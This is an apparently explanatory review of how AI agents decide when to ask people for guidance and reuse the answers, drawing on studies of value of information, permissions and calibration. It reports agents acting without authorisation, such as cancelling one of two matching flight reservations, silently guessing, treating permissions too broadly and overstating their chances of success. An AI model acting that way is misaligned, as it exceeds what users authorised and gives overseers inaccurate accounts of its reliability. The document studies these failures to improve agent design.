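# How AI agents at work ask people for guidance and learn from the answers

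## What it means for an agent to ask and to learn from the answer

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for someone by taking actions over several steps, with software tools or in the physical world. Most current agents consist of a large language model, tools that the model can call (such as a search, a payment form or a file editor), and instructions from a developer and a user. No instructions cover every case, so an agent will eventually meet a novel situation, one that its instructions, training and stored answers do not settle. It can then guess, stop, or ask a person. If it asks, it can also store the answer and use it in similar cases instead of asking again.

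Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to order its supplies. The agent can search catalogues, read the budget and past orders, place orders and release payments. A researcher asks for an antibody that only one company has in stock. The laboratory has never bought from this company, which wants the full $1,800 in advance. The agent's instructions only cover suppliers that send an invoice after delivery, so they don't tell it what to do. It could pay, but if the company never delivers, the money is probably gone. It could drop the order, but that would delay an experiment. It could also write to the lab manager and ask what to do.

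### The loop from question to reuse

Writing to the manager is one step in a longer loop. The agent has to notice that it lacks guidance, decide whether to ask, send the question, record the answer, retrieve and apply it when a later case calls for it, and revise it if it turns out to be wrong or out of date.

Agents often fail at the first step, which is noticing that they need to ask. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations fitted the name. When the search showed one record and included the other only in its count of matches, 23 of 36 older models went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it showed both records, 6 did. The newest Claude and GPT models opened the second record every time and then held back. But when the search returned one match and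 gave no hint of another, even those models went ahead in at least 93% of runs. A better model would not have helped. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup available to an agent gives the same results whether one reservation fits or two, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking its first question. Noticing therefore depends partly on how the tools are designed. It also depends on the prompt. The older models' instructions stated only their role, and adding one line that limited action to what the user's words authorised cut their rate of going ahead from 54% to 9%. The same line also made most of them more reluctant to act when there was only one record.

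Once the agent has noticed a gap, it needs a rule, called its interaction policy, for choosing at each step whether to act, ask or stop. A developer may write this policy down, or the model may have learned it as a habit in training. Zhao and colleagues propose as a standard that the agent look a thing up when a read-only call can settle it and ask the user when none can. For example, the purchasing agent can look up whether the company has a registration number, but it has to ask whether the manager minds the risk. The standard also allows an agent to act first and disclose its doubt, provided the user can still undo the action.

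An interaction policy can fail through silent guessing or over-asking. Silent guessing means filling a gap with an assumption without telling anyone. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes this from asking and waiting, asking while going ahead, going ahead but flagging the assumption, and leaving out whatever depends on the missing information. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out in *Designing for Doubt* (2026) that silent guessing leaves no record of what the agent did not know and no moment at which a person could have stepped in. Over-asking means asking people questions that the agent could have settled itself or that do not matter.

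An agent should decide whether to ask a question based on the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do with the answer than without it. A question has no value if the answer could not change what the agent does, however unsure the agent is. The agent's estimate of this value depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that is 95% sure but right 60% of the time will skip questions it needed to ask.

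The agent can then ask its question in an ordinary message or through a tool that developers add for the purpose, such as ask_human. Suppose the manager replies, "Fine, they're reputable." The agent has to interpret this reply to record it outside the model as a stored answer. "Pay this company in advance" and "prepayment is fine for reputable companies" are both plausible notes, but they will lead to different payments next month.

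Even a good answer can cause mistakes in the last steps. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that asks before acting, acts on the notes it retrieves and takes corrections afterwards. They illustrate it with a user, Kate, who tells the agent that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, the agent brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The agent has over-generalised by applying her answer to a case it was not meant to cover. On the third day it follows its notes and brings tea, but she now wants coffee. This is drift, a change in what the person wants after the agent has stored the answer. The agent would not have asked first in either case, because its notes seemed to settle the question. Only a correction afterwards could fix the notes, so the loop needs a revision step.

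### Learning without retraining

The idea that a learner should choose its own questions is much older than language models. In active learning, a field of machine learning that dates back at least to the early 1990s, the learner picks from a large pool of unlabelled examples those whose labels would help it most, often the ones it is least sure of, and a person labels only these. Learning by imitation has a different problem. When a learner that copies an expert makes a small mistake, it lands in a state the expert never visited and has no example to follow. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by letting the learner act and having the expert label the states it reached with the right action. The learner is then retrained with these labels added to the data, and the process repeats. Later work also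 took the expert's effort into account. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained a simulated assistant to work out which of two kinds of object to collect by watching a partner move around a small grid. When each move by the partner carried a penalty, the pair earned an average reward of 3.6, against 1.2 for a partner working alone.

Active learning and DAgger both feed the answers back into training, where they change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A deployed agent rarely learns this way because its weights stay fixed for long stretches. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives three reasons: an update needs training infrastructure, risks making the model lose abilities it had before, and requires new evaluation and safety checks. (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for The Memory Company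 and test its shared memory system for agents in the paper, so they have an interest in the point.) For the manager's reply to have any effect next month, it has to be stored somewhere other than the weights.

In-context learning makes this possible. A language model computes its output from everything in its input, so adding a note there can change what the model does without changing its weights. If the purchasing agent's input includes "this laboratory never prepays more than $500", the agent will probably hold back the $1,800, but the effect lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the input. The model may also misread or ignore the note, since nothing forces it to comply.

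An agent that has worked for a year may have more notes than its input can usefully hold, and most of them will be irrelevant to the current order. Retrieval is the search through stored answers for the relevant ones. The software may match words, or it may turn each note and the current order into lists of numbers and pick the notes whose numbers are closest to the order's. It then copies the best matches into the input, so the agent cannot use a note that the search misses. In the system that Tablan and colleagues use, every note includes a question that a future agent might ask in the middle of a task, and the search relies mainly on that question.

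Deployment also changes the consequences of a mistake. A learner in training can usually get an example wrong and try again, but the laboratory may never recover a payment to a fraudulent supplier. Mistakes also spread, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe, when later steps rely on an unverified assumption from an earlier one. After paying, the purchasing agent might tell the researcher a delivery date and cancel the search for an alternative, both based on a guess about the company.

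The person the agent asks also has other work to do. Annotators in a training project are there to answer, and several of them may label the same example, but the lab manager might send a single four-word reply the next day. The agent therefore has to learn more from one answer than a training procedure would, and it has fewer chances to check that it understood.

### Four kinds of gap

How widely the manager's answer applies depends on what the agent was missing. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should check with a user, separates asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish a missing input, a state the agent cannot verify, and a missing authorisation. Neither scheme has a separate category for preferences or for judgements about what is acceptable, though answers of these kinds apply to later tasks differently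 enough to need one.

The simplest thing an agent can ask for is a missing fact, such as whether the supplier is registered or whether the bank account on the quotation belongs to it. The agent can reuse the answer in any task, for anyone in the laboratory, for as long as it stays true. But the person who is easiest to ask may be a poor source. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a method for keeping agents within an organisation's rules, includes the principle that the agent must use a tool to verify any condition on which a policy depends, and never rely on the user's word for it. If the researcher writes that finance has already vetted the supplier, the agent should check the finance records.

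When an agent asks about a preference, the person's answer is the best evidence available. The manager might prefer to wait two weeks for a familiar supplier rather than pay an unfamiliar one in advance. Her answer helps the agent predict what she would want for similar orders, but it may be useless for predicting what the manager of the laboratory next door would want. Her preference can also depend on circumstances she did not mention, as Kate's did, and it can change without any event that the agent could look up. The agent should therefore reuse her answer as a default that she can override.

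Of the answers an agent can get, permission should be read the most narrowly. An agent can know every fact and preference and still lack permission. For example, the manager may want the antibody, but that doesn't authorise the agent to spend $1,800 on it. The system in *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records separately whether each value is current and whether the user has authorised it. A fresh quotation of $120 is current, but under a price cap of $100 the agent may not pay it until the user raises the cap. Permission also covers only what the user approved. If she books flights for two passengers, her approval of a seat for one does not extend to the other. If she changes the second passenger's date, the system cancels any permission that depended on the old date and leaves the first passenger's booking alone. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a similar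 separation. Any answer may update what the agent believes, but only a verified consent or withdrawal changes its ledger of permissions. These rules are strict because an agent that generalises from permissions, as it reasonably would from facts, gives itself powers that nobody granted.

The fourth kind of gap concerns what is acceptable. For example, the new supplier might offer to mark the antibody as already delivered so that the payment passes the university's checks. Even if the agent knows all the facts and the manager is keen to approve, it is doubtful whether anyone should accept. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies conversations between people and chatbots, distinguishes judgements about what is good or bad from descriptions of how things are. It notes that a user who asks "should I do X?" in an ethically charged situation is often handing over both the decision and the judgement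 that the decision is right. The decision and the judgement are also separate when an agent asks a person. The agent learns for later cases mostly from the reason the manager gives. If she says "no, because it would mislead the finance office", her reason also bears on a backdated receipt, or on an order split in two to stay under a spending limit, though neither looks much like a prepayment. A bare "no" would settle only this invoice. Another manager might also reach a different verdict, so one person's answer carries less authority here than it does on her own preferences.

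People have trouble telling these kinds apart. Three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios in Pochampally's test agreed better on whether the agent should go ahead at all (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on which of four responses was right (0.44). Many real questions also contain more than one gap. When Pochampally had a simulated user reply with a plain "yes", the reply resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time and mixed ones far less reliably. The manager's "Fine, they're reputable" is a mixed answer. With it, the manager asserts a fact about the company, hints at a preference about risk, and permits one payment. An agent that stores the whole reply as a single rule will reuse at least one of those parts wrongly.

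### Asking and handing over

An agent that asks for guidance continues the task once it has an answer, whereas an agent that hands over leaves a person to do the task, or at least the part the agent could not do. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat these as separate responses, and recommend that the agent tell the person taking over what it tried, which condition it could not meet and what remains to be decided.

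In September 2026 Meta was testing a handover of this kind for Muse, its personal assistant agent, which can telephone businesses to book a haircut or check whether an item is in stock. Some businesses hung up when they heard an AI, so Meta let Muse pass requests to human contractors and turned the feature on for half of its employees, according to a Reuters report on internal company posts (*Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, The Business Times). Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an internal announcement in which the contractor "places the call and works it through". Meta said each call ended with a transcript and a summary for the user. A vice-president at Meta wrote that some tests with human callers reached success rates of 95 to 98%, above the rate for AI calls. Employees objected that contractors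 would hear private information, and one tester learned only afterwards that a human had made the call. Meta withdrew the feature for the time being. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* reports that Meta has since opened Muse's phone calls to paying subscribers.

This arrangement doesn't require Muse to learn. The contractor books the haircut, the user gets what she wanted, and Muse can be just as likely to fail on the next call. Meta could have used the transcripts to improve Muse, but the service works whether or not it did. A high success rate when contractors can take over calls is therefore poor evidence of the agent's ability, since it may mostly reflect the contractors' work.

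Google's Duplex, an earlier system for booking by telephone, both handed work to people and learned from them. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that in 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and 15% of those the AI began needed a person to intervene. When Google moved Duplex into a new kind of task, experienced operators also supervised it in real time until it reached the quality Google wanted. On a smaller scale, the purchasing agent's manager can also take over or teach. She can pay the supplier herself, which gets the antibody ordered quickly, or she can tell the agent what to do and why, which takes longer today but gives it guidance it can use when the next company asks for money in advance.

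## When a question is worth its cost, and which question to ask

Even if the lab manager replies in four words, she has to stop what she is doing, read the question and think, and the order waits in the meantime. An agent therefore needs a way to weigh the benefit of an answer against the interruption and delay. Decision theorists have had one since at least 1961, when Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer wrote about the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapt it to agents built on language models.

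### The value of an answer

Write b(s) for the probability that the agent gives to each possible state of affairs s, and U(s, a) for how well action a would turn out in that state. If the agent had to act now, it would choose the action with the best average result. The value of acting now is

V(b) = the maximum over actions a of Σ b(s) × U(s, a), summed over states s.

If the agent asks question q and hears answer y, its beliefs change and it can choose its action again. It doesn't yet know which answer it will hear, so it averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability:

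VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b after hearing y) − V(b), summed over answers y.

The agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c, the cost of the question, and act otherwise.

Suppose a new supplier wants a deposit, and the purchasing agent estimates a 0.05 probability that paying would be a mistake that leaves the laboratory $200 worse off than not paying. Without asking, the agent does best to pay, because most such orders are sound and refusing them all would cost more than the occasional mistake. The average loss from mistaken payments is 0.05 × $200 = $10. If the manager can always tell a bad supplier from a good one, her answer prevents this loss, so it is worth $10. If interrupting her costs $15, the agent should pay without asking.

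A small error in the agent's estimate of its own chance of being wrong can reverse this decision. If that chance were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the answer would be worth $16 and the agent should ask. The manager may also make mistakes. If the chance is 0.05 but she would recognise only half of the bad suppliers, her answer would be worth $5.

An answer can sound important and still be worth nothing by this measure. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent plans a blend of ingredients for sweets, but its records hold outdated prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent would do the same thing whether or not it asked. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it has value.

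### Leaving it, asking or acting

The agent may also be able to leave the matter alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out when a program should do this, using LookOut, an assistant he had built with colleagues at Microsoft Research. LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

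Each of these options has one utility if the user wants help and another if not. As the probability that the user wants help rises from 0 to 1, an option's expected utility moves in a straight line from the second value to the first, and LookOut should choose the option whose expected utility is highest. In an invented example, opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing scores 0.3 and 1, and asking scores 0.8 and 0.7. LookOut should then do nothing below a probability of about 0.38, ask between 0.38 and 0.78, and open the calendar above that. Asking is best in the middle range because it scores only slightly below the right choice and well above the wrong one, whether or not the user wants help.

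The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut needs a higher probability before it acts. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the required probability is lower. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time before an offer of help when the email was longer, so LookOut waited longer before offering help. For the purchasing agent, the $15 is therefore an average. The same question might cost $5 while the manager is going through her messages and $50 while she is writing a grant application.

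Current methods treat this cost crudely. Dong and colleagues assign a fixed cost to each question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases the cost on a message's length, with no cost up to a set number of words and a progressively higher cost beyond that. Neither rule accounts for what the person is doing at the time.

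Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider a case that Horvitz's calculation leaves out, in which the agent acts first and hears from the user afterwards. Their method, REVOIR, compares the estimated value of asking and then acting with that of acting and then perhaps being corrected. (They use "value of information" for the expected result after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now, but the comparison leads to the same kind of decision.) They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a language model playing the user, once with the agent's first answer final and once with the user able to correct it. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the rival methods asked more.

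By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent can place an order without asking if the manager has until the evening to cancel it, will see it before then, and can cancel it as quickly as she could answer a question. It should ask before making a bank transfer, because her correction would come too late to recover the money.

### Estimating the value with a language model

To use the formula, an agent needs probabilities, utilities and a forecast of what the person will say. Dong and colleagues get most of these by prompting the model. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. Candidate questions must be yes-or-no or multiple-choice. For each one, the model predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, then re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given that answer. The agent calculates how much better its best action would be after each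 answer, averages the results and subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process until no question has a positive net value.

The researchers tested this on a guessing game in which the model identified one of 100 animals or diagnosed one of 15 diseases, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The rival methods included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Each rival used the best of nine settings for each penalty per question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 5.01 and the best rival 3.65. At a penalty of 0.10, the agent scored 1.38 and the best rival 2.28. At 0.20, the agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0.

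The last result suggests that the model's estimates were inaccurate. An agent can always ignore an answer, so if its beliefs are sound, an answer cannot make its choice worse on average. An agent that asks only when an answer's true value exceeds the cost of asking should therefore do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. This agent did worse, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers. Such an error does little harm when the cost of asking is low, because most questions are worth asking anyway, and matters most when the cost is high, as it is for an agent that interrupts a busy person.

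### Counting the later cases

So far the agent has valued the manager's answer only for the present order. If it stores the answer, it may avoid mistakes on later orders too. Continuing the illustration, suppose that four similar deposits will come up this year, that each carries the same $10 risk, and that the stored answer will hold in each with probability 0.8. The answer is now worth

10 + 4 × 0.8 × 10 = $42,

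which is well above the $15 cost, so the agent should ask. Even one later case would be enough, since 10 + 0.8 × 10 = $18.

An agent that looks at one case at a time would never find this out. On each of the five orders, it would compare the $10 expected loss with the $15 cost of asking and decide not to ask. By the end of the year, it would have accepted $50 of expected losses to avoid one $15 interruption.

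Reuse can also do harm. The agent can't tell in advance which of the four cases the answer fits, so it will apply the answer to all of them and make an average of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 wrong applications. Suppose each wrong application costs L dollars more than guessing would have. The net gain from asking is then 42 − 15 − 0.8 × L, which is negative once L exceeds $33.75. If a misapplied answer would typically let through a $200 mistake that the agent would otherwise have avoided, asking in order to reuse the answer makes the laboratory worse off.

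The general condition for asking is

v + n × [h × v − (1 − h) × L] > c,

where v is what the answer saves in one case, n is the number of later cases, and h is the probability that the answer holds in each. The part in square brackets is the value of one reuse. In the example it is 8 − 0.2 × L, so it stays positive until L reaches $40. If L is $37, the agent gains from using an answer it already has, but the gain is too small to justify interrupting anyone to get one. Above $40 it should ignore the note and treat each later order as new. The agent can only learn h by seeing how its stored answers fare in new cases, and n is a forecast that may be wrong as well. If the laboratory never orders from a new supplier again, the answer was worth $10 after all.

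*On-the-Job Learning with Bayesian Decision Theory* (Werling, Liang and colleagues, 2015) describes a system, LENSE, that made this kind of saving but did not consider it when deciding whether to ask. LENSE started with no training data and had to mark which words in a stream of sentences named people, places or organisations. Before committing to an answer, it could ask online workers, who were right about 70% of the time, to label individual words. It simulated many possible sequences of questions and replies, and chose the course that maximised expected accuracy on the current sentence minus a penalty for each question and for the time taken. It then trained its model on the replies.

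LENSE asked 0.45 questions per word and scored 88.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels. A majority vote of five workers on every word scored 87.3. LENSE also asked fewer questions as it learned. In a second test, on whether film reviews were positive, its questions declined only when the model had a rich description of each review to learn from. With a simple description based on single words, it soon stopped improving and had to keep asking. For the purchasing agent, this suggests that asking fewer questions over time depends on recording enough about each case to recognise similar ones.

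The fall in questions was a by-product, because LENSE's utility had no term for later sentences. Including them would have favored asking more at the start, when each reply could help with the most later sentences. The decision rules of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look one question ahead within one task, so they also assign no value to an answer's usefulness in later tasks.

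### Splitting the possibilities

Once an agent decides to ask something, it has to choose a question. A common method is to choose the one with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and H is in bits. The expected information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

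Suppose a researcher asks for "the usual antibody" and eight products match equally well. The agent's uncertainty is 3 bits. If four of the products come from rabbits and four from mice, asking which animal the antibody should come from leaves four candidates whatever the answer, and gains 1 bit. Asking "Is it this one?" about a single product gains only 0.54 bits, because the answer will probably be no and leave seven. Three questions that each halve the list will always find the product, while going through the list one at a time takes more than four on average.

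*Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) applies this to image search. A model proposes questions, such as whether the background should stay the same, and predicts how a user looking for each candidate picture would answer. It then selects the question that divides the candidates most evenly, avoiding questions whose answers the earlier exchange already implies.

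Most requests don't come with a list of candidates. *CLAIM* (2026) instead has several language models answer the request and groups their answers by meaning. If the answers fall into many groups, the request is probably ambiguous. For each possible question, the method simulates the user's reply and has the models answer again. It then picks the question that makes their answers agree most.

Doing all this for every request is slow, so some researchers train a model to produce informative questions directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the model earns a reward when the exchange raises the probability it gives to what the user wanted. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models on the choices of a separate program that picks the question with the highest expected gain. The skill did not transfer to a task left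 out of training, so a model trained this way on booking flights may be no better at asking about laboratory supplies.

A more basic weakness of information gain is that it counts every bit as equally useful. If a parcel is equally likely to arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday and nobody cares which, asking about the day gains one bit but is worth nothing. Asking whether a supplier is one of the bad 5% saves $10, though it gains at most 0.29 bits. An agent that ranked the two questions by information gain would ask about the parcel.

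Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two versions that tried to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the result. On the ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, all three were about equally accurate when the first answer was final, but the other versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Choosing questions by information gain therefore got the agent the information it needed, but also led it to ask many unnecessary questions.

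They also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR, which had seen examples of other users, satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as often. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. The users in both tests were language models, and real people may lose patience sooner or answer less clearly.

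### Finding the fact that matters

The agent in these examples already knows what it is unsure about, but often an agent first has to work out what is missing. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) introduces a test of this ability called HotpotQA-FLM. It uses trivia questions that can only be answered by combining facts from Wikipedia, with one necessary fact deleted from the text that accompanies each question. For example, a model might be asked which years a certain president served and given a text that identifies him as Nixon but no longer says when he was in office.

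The model under test reads what is left and writes one question. A second model replies with a sentence chosen from a pool that contains the deleted fact, the other relevant facts and about 39 irrelevant ones. A third model attempts the trivia question with this reply added. Toles and colleagues score the question by the share of lost performance the reply restores, where 0% means the reply did not help and 100% means it worked as well as having all the original facts. This is close to measuring the value of information after it is received, because a question scores well only if the reply improves the final answer.

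They ran 400 examples for which a person had also written questions:

| Who wrote the question | Reply contained the deleted fact | Lost performance regained |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 68.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on its own successful questions | 45.3% | 39.1% |
| Program that repeats the trivia question | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.0% | 11.8% |

In the Nixon example, GPT-4o asked which president the man had served under, although that was already in the text. The person asked when Nixon was president. The trained version of Llama obtained the deleted fact more often than GPT-4o but improved fewer final answers, 72 compared with GPT-4o's 80. Llama's training had rewarded it for getting the fact, whether or not the fact changed the result.

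The gap between person and model is large, but the comparison is narrow. One of the researchers, who presumably knew how the test worked, wrote all the human questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A reply could improve the final answer in only 28.5% of the examples, so the percentages in the last column depend on little more than a hundred cases. The model that chose the replies also seems to have tended to choose sentences that shared words with the question, which would explain why merely repeating the task did better than Llama 3.

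Tang and colleagues tested much newer agents on a harder version of the problem. In their benchmark, Ask2Decide, an agent has to plan delivery routes, staff rosters and similar operations from records that are incomplete or out of date, while a simulated operator knows the missing facts. A solver computes the value of learning each fact by finding the safest plan without knowing whether the fact is true, then measuring the most that plan could fall short of the best one. Unlike the value of information, this worst-case measure ignores how likely the fact is to be true. Most facts that matter are paired with one that sounds just as important but makes no difference. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not.

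Before submitting a first plan, the models uncovered 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of the irrelevant twins. These ranges leave out GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the test, planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. On a set of larger problems, it asked 11.2 questions per task and still uncovered only 37% of the relevant facts. On those problems, all the models that regularly asked questions uncovered roughly as many twins as relevant facts. Asking more questions would not have helped them much, because they weren't targeting the facts the plan depended on.

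The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows, which makes choosing a question harder. In the same vehicle task, the 10:00 return has a value of 0.353 (on a scale where 1 is the loss from an unworkable plan) for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other missing facts. The value of a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes instead rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent that evaluates one question at a time would see no reason to ask about the ride limit until it had learned something else.

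An agent can reduce this problem by drafting a plan before it asks, then checking which unknown facts would break the plan or make another one better. The purchasing agent might list the order, the payment and the delivery date, and find that the plan depends on the freezer having space on the day the antibody arrives. It would not have thought to ask about the freezer while it was considering only the supplier.

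### Questions that people answer

An agent learns nothing from a question that nobody answers. In 2022, before chatbots based on large language models were widely used, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues at Stanford University described an agent that learned this from experience. According to Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), the agent spent eight months looking at pictures on a photo-sharing platform and asked questions of roughly 236,000 people, many of whom had taken the photographs. It did this to learn to recognise things that its training data had not covered.

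People often ignored questions like "What type of animal is that?" or answered them with a joke. They were more likely to respond helpfully to "Is that a dog I see?", with answers such as "No, that's a deer." The agent tracked which questions drew useful answers, adjusted what it asked, and periodically retrained on what it had learned. By the end it had more than doubled its ability to recognise new things in these people's pictures.

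The open question should have been better if only information gain mattered, since its answer could be any animal and a yes or no rules out much less. But an agent has to multiply the value of an answer by the probability of getting one. If the answer to a detailed question is worth $40 but the manager answers only 30% of such messages, asking it is worth $12 on average. If the answer to a simpler question is worth $20 and she answers 80% of the time, asking it is worth $16.

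The person may also be willing to help but not know the answer. Toles and colleagues suggest that factual questions should require as little recall as possible. "Did you earn more than $X?" is easier to answer than "Exactly how much did you earn?", and a yes or no may be all the agent needs.

Even people who answer tend to say less than an agent might expect. Tang and colleagues compared 19 people playing the operator in 79 sessions with a language model playing the same part. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint but left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7% of the language model's replies. An agent that uses a language model to predict the manager's answer may therefore expect too much from a single question.

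### This case or a rule

The purchasing agent could ask "May I pay this supplier?" or "May I prepay any supplier below $500?" The first is easier to answer, but a yes permits only this payment. In the illustration, the first question is therefore worth $10, and the agent should not ask it. The other $32 is available only if the manager gives permission that covers the later orders.

The second question is harder for her to answer because she has to think about suppliers she hasn't seen. Suppose this raises the cost from $15 to $25. The net gain before subtracting the cost of misapplied answers is then $42 − $25 = $17, and it disappears once each misapplied answer costs more than $21.25, down from $33.75. Asking for a rule makes sense when similar cases are common and a mistake in one costs little. If a mistake would be expensive, the agent should ask about each case that is worth the interruption.

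The agent also has to choose how broad a rule to propose. A limit of $5,000 would cover more orders than one of $500, but the manager's answer would be right for a smaller share of them, and each mistake could cost ten times as much. The manager may also agree to a rule without thinking of its exceptions. "Any supplier below $500" would allow three deposits of $450 to the same company in one week, which she would probably have refused if asked. The agent can make the rule more likely to hold by adding conditions it can check itself, such as that the company is on the official register and that the laboratory has no other deposit outstanding with it.

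Existing tests give little guidance here because they score one task at a time, so an agent that learns a general rule scores no higher than one that learns only the answer for the present case. Tang and colleagues also instruct their operators to answer only questions about specific objects, because otherwise an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and receive every missing fact at once. A real manager could answer that question, but she would have to think of everything relevant herself, and she may not realise what the agent doesn't know.

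The agent can also put both questions in one message: "May I pay this company a $200 deposit? If so, may I do the same for other registered suppliers below $500?" The order gives her a concrete example to judge the rule by. If she only has time to answer the first question, and says yes, the agent can still go ahead with this order.

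## How an agent can tell that it does not know

So far the purchasing agent has been given a 0.05 probability that paying a new supplier would be a mistake, but a real agent has to estimate this number. Researchers have tried several signals of doubt. The agent can state its confidence, or software can read the probabilities the agent's model assigned to its words. Software can also compare several attempts at the same case, compare several learned estimates of what each action is worth, or measure how much the case differs from earlier ones.

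### Stated confidence

The signal that takes the least computation is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. The prompt gives the model the task and the work so far, and asks for the estimate as a number. This works with any model, including those that return only text.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It did this from the task and existing code alone, after seeing the finished solution, and after an instruction to look for bugs in the solution. The averages were far too high:

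| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted after seeing the solution | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

An overconfident agent could still be useful if it were more confident about the tasks it solved than about those it failed. Kaddour and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimated chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. The estimates made before the attempt scored 0.53 to 0.64, and those made after seeing the solution scored 0.51 to 0.58. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but seeing the solution clearly didn't help much. In one task, which added a dark-mode option to a web browser, the agent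 first estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that it did not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

Overconfidence by itself is easy to correct. If a developer has a record of past estimates and outcomes, she can fit a curve that converts each estimate into the success rate that usually goes with it. The usual measure of how far estimates are from success rates is expected calibration error. To calculate it, she groups the estimates into bands, finds the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. For the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after seeing the solution, a fitted curve cut this error from 0.42 to 0.01.

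But the curve cannot add information. The original estimates barely separated successes from failures, so most of the corrected ones will lie close to 35%. An agent that gives every task a 35% chance can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell which tasks to ask about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports slightly better results. It compares three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. All three gave inflated numbers, but these were still useful for ranking cases.

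The error can also change during a task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had an agent answer 300 trivia questions by searching Wikipedia articles, and asked it at every step how likely its final answer was to be right. At the first step, its average estimate was 17 percentage points below its success rate. At the sixth and last possible step, which only the hardest questions reached, the estimate was 32 points too high. Averaging over all steps hid most of the error because the underestimates and overestimates partly cancelled out. A baseline that used only the step number had a lower calibration error than the agent's estimates, 0.046 compared with 0.125, though it was slightly worse at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. The agent ran on a model from 2024, so the errors of current models may differ in size.

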